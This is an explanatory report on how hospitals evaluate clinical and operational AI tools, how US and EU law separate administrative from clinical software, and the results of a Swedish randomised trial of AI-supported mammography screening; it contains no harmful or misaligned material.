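# Clinical and operational AI in health systems: deciding which uses need the closest scrutiny

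## What health systems use AI for, and how much they check it

Health systems, the organisations that own and run hospitals and clinics, use both clinical and operational artificial intelligence (AI). Clinical AI is software whose makers intend it to inform the diagnosis, treatment or monitoring of a patient. Operational AI is software that helps run the organisation, including its beds, staffing, scheduling, billing and discharge planning. Many laws and surveys call this "administrative AI". Hospitals usually check clinical tools thoroughly before relying on them but check operational tools only lightly, because they believe that a scheduling error, unlike a wrong diagnosis, cannot kill a patient.

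Clinical and operational AI are both now common. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. About 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare, 53% to help with scheduling and 53% to help with billing.

### Purpose and risk

Clinical AI includes software that flags a possible collapsed lung on a chest X-ray for the radiologist, and programs that score each inpatient's risk of a fall. Other clinical programs read the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system for patient records, and alert nurses to early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Operational AI includes models that estimate who will miss an outpatient appointment, models that help divide up operating-room time, and models that predict which patients will pay their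 bills. The American Hospital Association (2026), the main trade body for US hospitals, asks about all six uses in its yearly questionnaire on hospital computing. All but the X-ray software are predictive models, meaning statistical or machine-learning models that give a probability or score for a future event.

The labels "clinical" and "operational" describe what a tool is for, not how much harm it can do. In an example from *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), a hospital installs software to optimise its operating-room schedule. Staffing costs may change, and so may the wait for urgent surgery. If patients then do worse, managers may notice it in their quality reports but never trace it to the software, because nobody is required to evaluate a scheduling tool.

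Prior authorisation, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before giving certain treatments, is a similar case. Hospitals use AI to write the requests and insurers use AI to sort them. This is paperwork, but disputes over requests delay patients' care, as Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes. Angus and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether AI has made insurers refuse more often.

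Some tools are hard to classify as either clinical or operational. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, but it may also prepare the bill and suggest a diagnosis. Angus and colleagues call such tools hybrid. Other tools have a single function that could be classified either way. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) counts models that pick out high-risk outpatients as clinical, since the scores guide follow-up care. A hospital with only forty follow-up places a week could just as well call the same model operational, since it would use the scores to ration those places. Legislators distinguish the two categories mostly by the purpose a maker states for its product.

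### What scrutiny consists of

Scrutiny has three parts: oversight (who approves a tool and who can stop it), validation (what evidence the hospital requires) and ethical review (whether anyone asks if the use is fair and acceptable).

Health systems vary widely in how they oversee AI. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres and told Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, that oversight ranged from a standing committee reviewing every tool that involved machine learning to one person making the decisions. Formal arrangements have since become more common. In a 2025 survey of health systems' finance chiefs, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, 70% reported some kind of process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier, though having "some kind"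 of process is a low bar. Many hospitals also sort tools into risk tiers that determine how much review each needs. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began to certify them for responsible use of AI, including how they monitor and validate its safety, but HIT Consultant (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary.

Validation can range from a quick look at a vendor's brochure to a randomised trial. For a single hospital, the most important step is local validation, which means testing the tool on its own patients and in its own workflow before relying on it. Monitoring means repeatedly checking the tool's accuracy, use and effects after launch. Testing on old records cannot show how staff will act on the output. According to Angus and colleagues, few AI tools have gone through a randomised trial, and published evaluations of operational tools are rare. They add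 that health organisations seldom evaluate any of their management strategies for effects on health.

An accurate tool can still fail an ethical review. For example, a hospital might use a model that predicts unpaid bills very well to send poor patients to debt collectors sooner. Only four of Nong's 13 centres described considering equity in how they governed AI. Patients seem to care more than hospitals do about the ethics of these uses. *How patients distinguish between clinical and administrative predictive models in health care* (2024) is a national survey of 1,488 US adults from late 2021. About 56% were comfortable with a model that helps diagnose stroke in an emergency, 37% with one that predicts missed appointments and 22% with one that predicts whether they will pay. People who had experienced discrimination in health care were less likely to be comfortable with the administrative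 models. This discomfort doesn't prove that the models cause harm, but it is a reason to ask whether a use is acceptable before asking how well it works.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital and 50 develop sepsis. An alert flags 120 patients, 40 of whom have it. The alert's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, is 40 out of 120, or 33%. Ten patients with sepsis get no alert, and staff answer two false alarms for every real one.

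At a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same software's positive predictive value would drop to 9%. If it still caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged the same share of patients without sepsis (80 out of 950, a little over 8%), it would flag 8 true cases and about 83 false ones. This is why a vendor's figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute for local validation.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value depend on the threshold, the score at which the alert goes off, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk should turn out to be cases. A model can rank patients well and still be badly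 calibrated. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities would leave the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but every forecast would be too low. This may matter little for an alert if someone lowers the threshold to match, but a bed manager who adds up the probabilities to estimate how many patients will go home tomorrow would get half the right number.

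None of these measures covers what people do with the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. In the first hospital above, it could harm the ten patients the alert missed, because a nurse who takes the lack of an alert as reassurance may look at them less carefully than before. Users of operational tools are prone to the same bias, perhaps more so. A nurse can see the patient, but a booking clerk who sees "likely to miss appointment" on a screen may have no other information to check it against.

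### What hospitals report

The best national evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's survey. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology complete it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), compares two years of answers from non-federal acute care hospitals. Of these hospitals, 2,547 replied in 2023 (58%) and 2,253 in 2024 (51%). Small, rural and independent hospitals reply less often, so the analysts gave more weight to answers from such hospitals.

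In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their EHR, up from 66% the year before. The growth was mostly in operational uses. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% and for scheduling from 51% to 67%, while the share using it to predict inpatients' risks, already above 90%, barely changed.

Most of these hospitals also reported checking their models on their own data. How good the picture looks depends on whether one counts hospitals that checked at least some of their models or only those that checked all or most:

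| Type of check | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% |

The 82% and 74% overstate how much hospitals check, because they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The right-hand columns are more informative, and they did improve. But in 2024, 15% of respondents did not know the answer for accuracy, and 21% did not know it for bias. Money and size also matter. Of the hospitals in larger systems, 76% had checked all or most models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Using the same year's survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US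 Hospitals* that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of them. A third did none of the three on that scale.

Nong and four colleagues had already analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 61% and 44% almost match the federal 2023 figures for "all or most models", so the fair comparison is with the following year's 71% and 57%. Comparing them with the federal 82% and 74% would overstate how much checking increased in a year.

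Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local evaluation than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues wrote that this "may reflect a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). Their other explanations for weak evaluation, listed in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), include cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires evaluation.

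The association asked each hospital what share of all its models it had evaluated, but did not ask about billing models or sepsis models separately. A hospital that had tested every clinical tool and no billing tool could truthfully answer "most". The pattern Nong and colleagues found across hospitals therefore fits the idea that operational tools get less attention, but it does not compare the two kinds of tool directly. They interpret the pattern as a possible misperception of risk, though the survey did not ask how risky managers thought their tools were.

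The newest survey answers date from April to October 2025. Richwine and colleagues analysed 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, which produces new text or images, and that 73% used it to draft notes from consultations. Their figures for billing and scheduling, both 53%, are shares of all hospitals, whereas the higher 2024 figures in the federal brief are shares of hospitals with predictive AI. As shares of all hospitals, the 2024 figures would be roughly 43% for billing and 48% for scheduling, so use has probably kept growing, although the 2025 count also included tools outside the EHR. They think generative AI spread so fast partly because hospitals see operational and administrative uses as lower risk. They published nothing on evaluation, so the latest figures on checking are still from 2024. The 2026 questionnaire has separate questions about evaluating predictive and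 generative AI, but again none that separates clinical from operational uses.

Some of the survey's limits will remain however often it is repeated. Hospital managers are reporting on their own hospitals, and "evaluated for accuracy" could mean a careful trial on live wards or a quick check against last year's records. The form does not distinguish between them. Angus and colleagues report that Robert Califf, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care. Yet 71% of hospitals with predictive AI say they have checked all or most of their models for accuracy. Both can be right if Califf has a much stricter test in mind than the managers do. The most important limit is that the survey does not measure harm, so it cannot show whether patients are safer in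 hospitals that check more of their models.

Nong is more worried about operational tools, although hospitals usually check clinical tools more closely. Nong told Tradeoffs that clinical care already has the FDA, malpractice law and hospital quality teams to catch a bad tool, and that the survey results did not suggest major clinical risks. Scheduling and billing have far less of this protection. A patient whose appointment is cut short, or whose debt goes to collectors early, may never learn that a score influenced the decision. Nong's argument is about missing safeguards, and nobody has yet measured the two kinds of harm side by side. A defender of the usual practice can answer that untreated sepsis kills within days, that few scheduling errors do, and that a small hospital that cannot afford to test everything should start with the tools whose errors can kill. Finding out whether the label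 "clinical" or "operational" is a good guide to how closely a hospital should examine a tool requires looking case by case at what tools do to patients.

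## How the law separates administrative from clinical software

In the United States, a tool's legal treatment depends mostly on whether it counts as a medical device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices largely by intended use, so a product is a device if its maker's stated purpose for it is diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The definition covers software as well as pacemakers and tongue depressors, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) points out. The FDA can demand evidence before many devices go on sale, and makers must report serious harm afterwards. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed five types of software function from the definition. One of them, in section 520(o)(1)(A) of the amended Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is software intended for "administrative support of a health care facility".

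### What counts as administrative support

Some of the examples in section 520(o)(1)(A) are bookkeeping, such as financial records, claims and bills, stock control, and the movement of samples through a laboratory. Few people want the FDA to approve a hospital's billing software. The list also includes appointment schedules and admissions, which affect patients more directly. A model that predicts missed appointments is scheduling software, even if clerks use it to double-book patients.

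Other examples affect who gets care at all. The list includes software that analyses old insurance claims to predict how much care people will use, and software that determines who is eligible for health benefits (insurers' algorithms are also subject to separate rules). It also includes "population health management", which usually means sorting a large group of patients by risk and offering extra help to those at highest risk. "Business analytics" is broad enough to cover most dashboards a hospital manager might buy. A product that the list does not name, such as a bed planner, can also qualify, because the word "including" introduces the list.

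The exclusion for administrative software is broad and has no conditions. By contrast, the exclusion for electronic patient records does not cover software that interprets the record for diagnosis or treatment, and the one for laboratory data does not cover software that interprets the data. Administrative software can make predictions and still fall outside device law, since predicting from claims is one of the listed examples. To qualify for the exclusion, a maker does not have to show that the software is accurate, explain its output or keep a person in charge.

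The FDA has written little about where administrative support ends. Its *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) covers the subject in two paragraphs. The agency explains that it had never regarded most administrative support functions as devices, and gives one example, laboratory computer systems. A function that manages the laboratory's workflow is administrative, but one that analyses data from a device and flags a result as out of range is a device, even inside the same product. In the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire, developers need only say whether the function is intended for administrative support. If they answer yes, the result is that the software is "likely not a device".

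According to the 2019 guidance, the FDA can bring an excluded function back under device law if it finds that the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The agency would need evidence of harm to make that finding, and it collects very little about administrative software.

### The conditions on clinical advice

Congress was stricter with clinical decision support, meaning software that advises health professionals about a patient's care. Such software escapes device law only if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets at length. The software must:

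1. leave alone medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, and patterns such as heart tracings;
2. work with medical information, such as test results, symptoms or treatment guidelines;
3. support or make recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
4. let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was a device, and so was software that scored a patient's risk of a particular disease. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device law against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A company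 can therefore sell a program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history without sending the program to the FDA first. The same applies to a program that scores the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

Under this policy, the FDA is choosing not to enforce, and it can reverse that choice. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that software that gives a single answer still fails the condition on recommendations. They think the FDA was often too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so developers must guess what the policy covers.

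Software for urgent decisions is still regulated as a device, because a professional in a hurry cannot review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm is a device, and so is a program that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict that a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital. The heart-risk score above would become a device if it predicted trouble in the next 24 hours. Yet the FDA has set no cut-off in hours. At the agency's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's Aneesh Deoras explained that software making some predictions about the next 24 hours can still fall outside device law. Software also doesn't become a device simply because the patients it scores are in intensive care.

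The FDA is concerned about urgency because, it argues, automation bias grows when people have no time to consider anything else. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a webinar on the older guidance, FDA officials argued that single answers also make the bias worse. The 2026 guidance omits that argument but still counts the level of automation as a factor. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it isn't evidence that nurses check alarms carefully when they are hurried.

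That test doesn't apply to administrative software. The exclusion for administrative support doesn't depend on whether the user has time to question the software's output, although a bed manager with ten minutes to find space for an ambulance patient may have no more time to question a forecast than a nurse has to question an alarm.

### What the FDA knows about harm

Congress requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. The fourth is the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). Staff searched journals and incident reports from mid-2022 to mid-2024, interviewed experts and read public comments. They included studies even if the design was weak. They found more benefits than risks across all five types of software.

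They found one incident report about administrative software. A user of a radiology management system added notes to one patient's exam and opened another exam before saving. The system then failed to send the first exam to the scheduling queue. Nobody reported harm, but the person who filed the report said the fault could have delayed care.

The studies of benefit are more numerous, but they have little relevance to the predictive tools that hospitals now buy. One hospital linked its pharmacy stock system to its EHR and improved the accuracy of its stock records by about 6%. A children's emergency department added a language section to its records, and staff then recognised more families who needed an interpreter. In another study, 49 health workers interviewed about using AI to find patients with language barriers saw benefits but worried about transparency and stigma. None of the studies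 that the FDA lists under health benefits and risks tested a model that predicts missed appointments, discharges or staffing needs.

One of them bears indirectly on prediction. Researchers compared the diagnosis codes in bills and EHRs with the full medical records of 669 eye patients. The codes were accurate for glaucoma and cataracts but poor for blindness and low vision. A model that learns from claims, which the statute lists as administrative, could therefore be badly wrong about people who cannot see well.

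The report's single incident in two years is weak evidence that administrative software is safe, because hospitals and makers don't have to report incidents involving non-device software. The FDA acknowledges that its count may be too low. The count is narrowed further because the FDA looks for risks that lead to a serious event, such as death, a hospital stay or permanent damage. If a scheduling model delayed a scan and a tumour grew in the meantime, the case would be counted only if somebody connected the two and chose to report it. No manager traces the effects of the operating-room scheduler described by Angus and colleagues, so any harm it caused would go unrecorded. The report therefore gives the FDA almost no evidence to justify using its safety valve.

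On 14 July 2026 the FDA's *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (2026) asked the public for evidence for the agency's next report, with replies due by 13 August. The topics were sensible for operational tools and included user training, oversight of recommendations and overreliance on software. Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) suggested that the request might be particularly relevant to organisations that use operational workflow tools, and that FDA policy could change if the new report identified significant risks.

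In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association urged the FDA to make the policy on single recommendations permanent and called for standards for evaluating AI medical devices after launch. It offered no evidence about scheduling, billing or bed management. The 2026 report had not appeared by the start of December.

### Laws that draw the line elsewhere

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, issued a rule under Section 1557 that forbids hospitals to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools" (section 92.210). Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of the protected characteristics as inputs, and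 to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

Section 92.210 covers only tools that support clinical decisions affecting patient care. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that these include paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, and that they may determine who is eligible for certain care. When HHS explained the rule, it excluded tools for scheduling, billing, staffing and stock management. A hospital's duty to look for risky tools therefore doesn't extend to its booking software, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to its health programmes.

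In October 2025 a federal court struck down certain provisions of the rule in a case about gender identity. HHS (2026) announced that the core protections remain in effect, and HHS's notice (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions are still in force. Enforcement is less certain. Hospitals had to comply with section 92.210 by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reports that the department had reorganised, changed its priorities and taken down some of its online guidance.

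A further change could weaken the protection against racial bias. Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, HHS used to apply a disparate impact test, which treated a practice as discriminatory if it harmed one racial group more than others without good reason, regardless of intent. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the department has dropped that test. Hospitals seldom set out to build a biased model, so proof of intent will usually be hard to find. The duties in section 92.210 remain in the regulations, but it may become harder to prove that a hospital's tool discriminates.

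California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, regulates AI-written patient messages according to their content. A hospital or clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must disclose that AI wrote the message and explain how to reach a person. The law exempts messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters, as well as any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. It therefore requires a notice on an unreviewed message explaining a normal cholesterol result, but not on one postponing an urgent scan by three weeks.

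Illinois's law on AI in therapy, passed in August 2025, has a middle category that the other laws lack. Therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as booking, reminders and billing. They may also use it for "supplementary support", such as preparing session notes, but they remain responsible for the output and need the client's written consent to record or transcribe the session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. These three categories suit hybrid tools such as AI scribes better than a two-way split does. Covington notes that the FDA has signalled that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, whereas health-service guidance in England treats some AI note-takers as medical devices.

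Federal rules for certified EHRs, the systems that meet the government's technical standards, did not distinguish between clinical and administrative software. The HTI-1 rule of 2024 covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation to support a decision. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied such a tool as part of its certified EHR had to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended use, its training data, the results of tests for validity and fairness, and the uses its developer warned against. The same disclosures were therefore required for a no-show predictor and a sepsis predictor. The rule set no minimum accuracy for either, and it didn't cover scheduling products that hospitals bought separately.

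In December 2025 HHS proposed to drop these requirements as part of a larger deregulation known as HTI-5. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported in October that the final version kept most of the proposal's core aims but stopped well short of the planned overhaul. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that health systems will now have to build their own ways of vetting clinical AI. Yesil is a physician who writes for a health-AI company, which may benefit if hospitals need help. Still, a hospital that relied on its vendor's fact lists can't assume the vendor will keep providing them, and should ask whether it will.

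The European Union's AI Act starts from the maker's intended purpose, as US device law does, and adds a list of sensitive uses. AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. AI that triages emergency patients is also high-risk, as is AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for public healthcare. The category also includes some systems for managing workers, such as those that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. A rota program is probably high-risk if it ranks nurses by their past reliability, but probably not if it matches shifts to contracts and qualifications.

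Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data and design for human oversight. Hospitals will have to monitor how the systems work and assign trained staff to oversee them. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties will not apply to much hospital logistics, including most software for forecasting beds, filling appointment slots and ordering supplies.

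### One discharge forecast under six laws

Suppose a model estimates each morning how likely each inpatient is to go home within 24 hours, using the patient's age, diagnosis and test results, and the day of the week. The maker sells it for bed planning, and a bed manager adds up the probabilities to estimate how many beds will come free. Later, with no change to the model or the maker's brochure, the hospital also displays each patient's probability on the screen that doctors use during ward rounds.

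| Law | The bed manager uses the total | Doctors see each patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Not a device | Probably still not a device, unless the maker promotes this use |
| Section 92.210 (discrimination) | Outside | Inside, if the score supports clinical decisions |
| California's AB 3030 | Outside | Outside, unless generative AI writes to the patient |
| Illinois therapy law | Outside | Outside, unless AI takes over therapeutic decisions |
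| HTI-1, as issued in 2024 | Inside, if part of a certified EHR | Inside, if part of a certified EHR |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk if the new purpose makes it a medical device of the kind that needs outside assessment |

The change matters least under US device law, because the maker sold an administrative product and the hospital's later use of it doesn't alter the maker's intention. If the maker began to advertise the score as a guide to who is ready to leave, the FDA could treat the advertisement as evidence of a new intended use. The forecast would then have to meet the four conditions on clinical advice or qualify for the FDA's leniency towards single answers.

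Software that predicts when patients will be discharged might well avoid being classed as a medical device. Ordinary test results count as medical information, but readings streamed from a bedside monitor would count as a pattern and make the software a device. The FDA now tolerates software that gives a single answer, such as one probability, where one score is clinically appropriate. Doctors on a ward round usually have time to question a forecast, provided that the software shows them what it is based on. The day of the week is an awkward input, because it predicts discharges but is not obviously medical information about the patient. Wording would also matter, because "60% likely to leave by tomorrow" informs a doctor, while "discharge today" comes close to a directive.

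The FDA regards the heart-failure program, which predicts that a patient will enter hospital, as a device. Software that predicts a patient's discharge can avoid that status, although a wrong discharge can lead to an emergency readmission.

Under section 92.210, the hospital's duty depends on how the hospital itself uses the forecast. While only the bed manager uses it, the forecast supports logistics. Once doctors consult it in deciding whom to send home, it supports clinical decisions, and because age is one of its inputs, the hospital has to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination against older or younger patients. To do so, the hospital first has to notice the change, which it might miss because it bought nothing new and signed no contract when the scores appeared on the doctors' screen.

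The California law could apply if the hospital used generative AI to tell patients about the forecast. "Please arrange a lift for tomorrow" is a scheduling message, but "Your infection is clearing, so you may go home tomorrow" concerns the patient's health and needs a notice unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. In Illinois, a psychiatric unit could use the bed total, but therapists could not rely on the score to decide when therapy ends.

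In Europe, whether software is high-risk depends on medical-device law, which counts software for the "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease as a device. Unlike a bed total, a score meant to help doctors decide whether a patient has recovered enough to leave could be both. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs assessment by an outside body, and a score that needed this assessment would be high-risk.

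### For and against intended use

The case for regulating software by its intended use is mainly practical. A maker can find out before launch which rules apply. A regulator can check the label and advertisements without visiting hospitals to see how the product is used. The rule is also fair to makers, who control what they promise but not how a hospital manager later uses the output. And it keeps the FDA's limited staff focused on products whose errors can directly lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, such as sepsis alarms, rather than on every spreadsheet that affects how long a patient waits.

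Makers can't call a product administrative while advertising it as a diagnostic aid, because the FDA can use the advertisement against them. The line is still less predictable than its defenders suggest. Bass, Berry & Sims describe companies that have nearly identical software for passing on patients' readings but disagree about whether it is a device. They also describe products that start outside device law but come under it as developers add features that analyse data or predict risk. Certainty about a product's legal status before sale is less useful if the product changes every few months.

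A more serious problem is that hospitals may use a tool's output for purposes other than the intended one. In the discharge example, the risk to patients rose when doctors began to see the scores, but US device law imposed no further requirements. This is function creep, the gradual use of a tool for decisions it was not approved for. It can happen without dishonesty, since a ward manager who already has the forecast may think it wasteful not to show it to the doctors. A tool can also be dangerous when used exactly as labelled, as when scheduling software delays urgent surgery.

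Classifying software by its actual use also has drawbacks. Nobody can check that use before the software is sold, and someone in each hospital has to keep monitoring it. Section 92.210 gives hospitals that job, though enforcement is uncertain. As a compromise, the EU AI Act classifies a system by its maker's stated purpose, but an organisation that changes that purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties. This gives a hospital a strong reason to think before it uses a bed-management score to guide patient care. The rule doesn't address harm from software used only for ordinary logistics.

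The FDA seems to recognise that a yes-or-no distinction is too crude for some software. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper in which risk depends partly on how independently software directs or takes action. The discussion paper suggests that the difference between informing and directing may be a matter of degree. The same scale would fit operational tools. A bed total that a manager weighs against other information would rank low, and a program that cancels appointments by itself would rank much higher. But the discussion paper concerns medical devices, so the scale applies only to software whose intended use already makes it a device.

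Intended use is a reasonable way to decide which makers need the FDA's permission to sell, but it doesn't tell a hospital how much checking to do, because a product can fall outside device law without anyone having found it safe. Voluntary standards can provide some of the missing checks, and a hospital is free to be stricter than the law. A hospital can also judge a tool by its actual use more easily than a regulator can, since it controls who sees the output and can review the tool again when those users change.

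## Two clinical tools: breast-screening software and sepsis alerts

Errors in breast-screening software and sepsis alerts can cost lives, but the two tools reached patients in different ways. Swedish researchers tested AI-supported screening in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women before suggesting that screening programmes consider it. In the United States, hundreds of hospitals were already using a sepsis alert when outside researchers reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in their test.

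### How the software decides who reads a mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because the second reader finds some cancers the first misses. The benefit is small. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Most women who attend screening have no cancer, so second readers spend most of their time on normal images, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

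The software is Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The company developed it with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Some were earlier mammograms on which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. The software looks for suspicious areas and gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determines how many radiologists read it:

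| Risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists who read it | Does the software mark suspicious areas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | No |
| 8–9 | About 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | Yes |

A score of 10 means an examination is among the most suspicious tenth, but most women with that score don't have cancer. In earlier studies of the same version, 87–90% of the cancers found by screening were in this group. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and nine in ten of those cancers are in this group, then about 5 of every 100 women who score 10 have cancer.

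A radiologist still reads every mammogram, so the software never clears anyone by itself. In MASAI, radiologists could see the software's score from the start, but they looked at the images before turning on its marks. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women flagged for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and any examination the software failed to process went through the usual reading.

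### What the trial found

The trial ran at four screening sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer assigned each examination at random after the images were taken, so neither the women nor the staff who took the X-rays knew which group it would be in. The radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the trial and waived written consent. Women learned of the trial from their screening invitations and could opt out.

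The researchers also set a safety limit in advance. Once 80,000 women had enrolled, they checked whether AI-supported reading was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued.

The final analysis covers 105,915 women, of whom 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The detection and workload figures below come from Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), which describes all three analyses of the trial. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

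| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and their rate was the trial's main outcome. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, which narrowly met that standard. This doesn't prove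 that AI reduces interval cancers, although the AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89).

The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 41 more cancers than standard reading. Of these, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in-situ cancers never do. Overdiagnosis would also raise the trial's figure for sensitivity, because harmless cancers count as much as deadly ones. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which with AI is 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

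Later screening rounds should help show whether AI finds dangerous cancers earlier. If it does, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women next time. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for studies of those rounds and of cost-effectiveness, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

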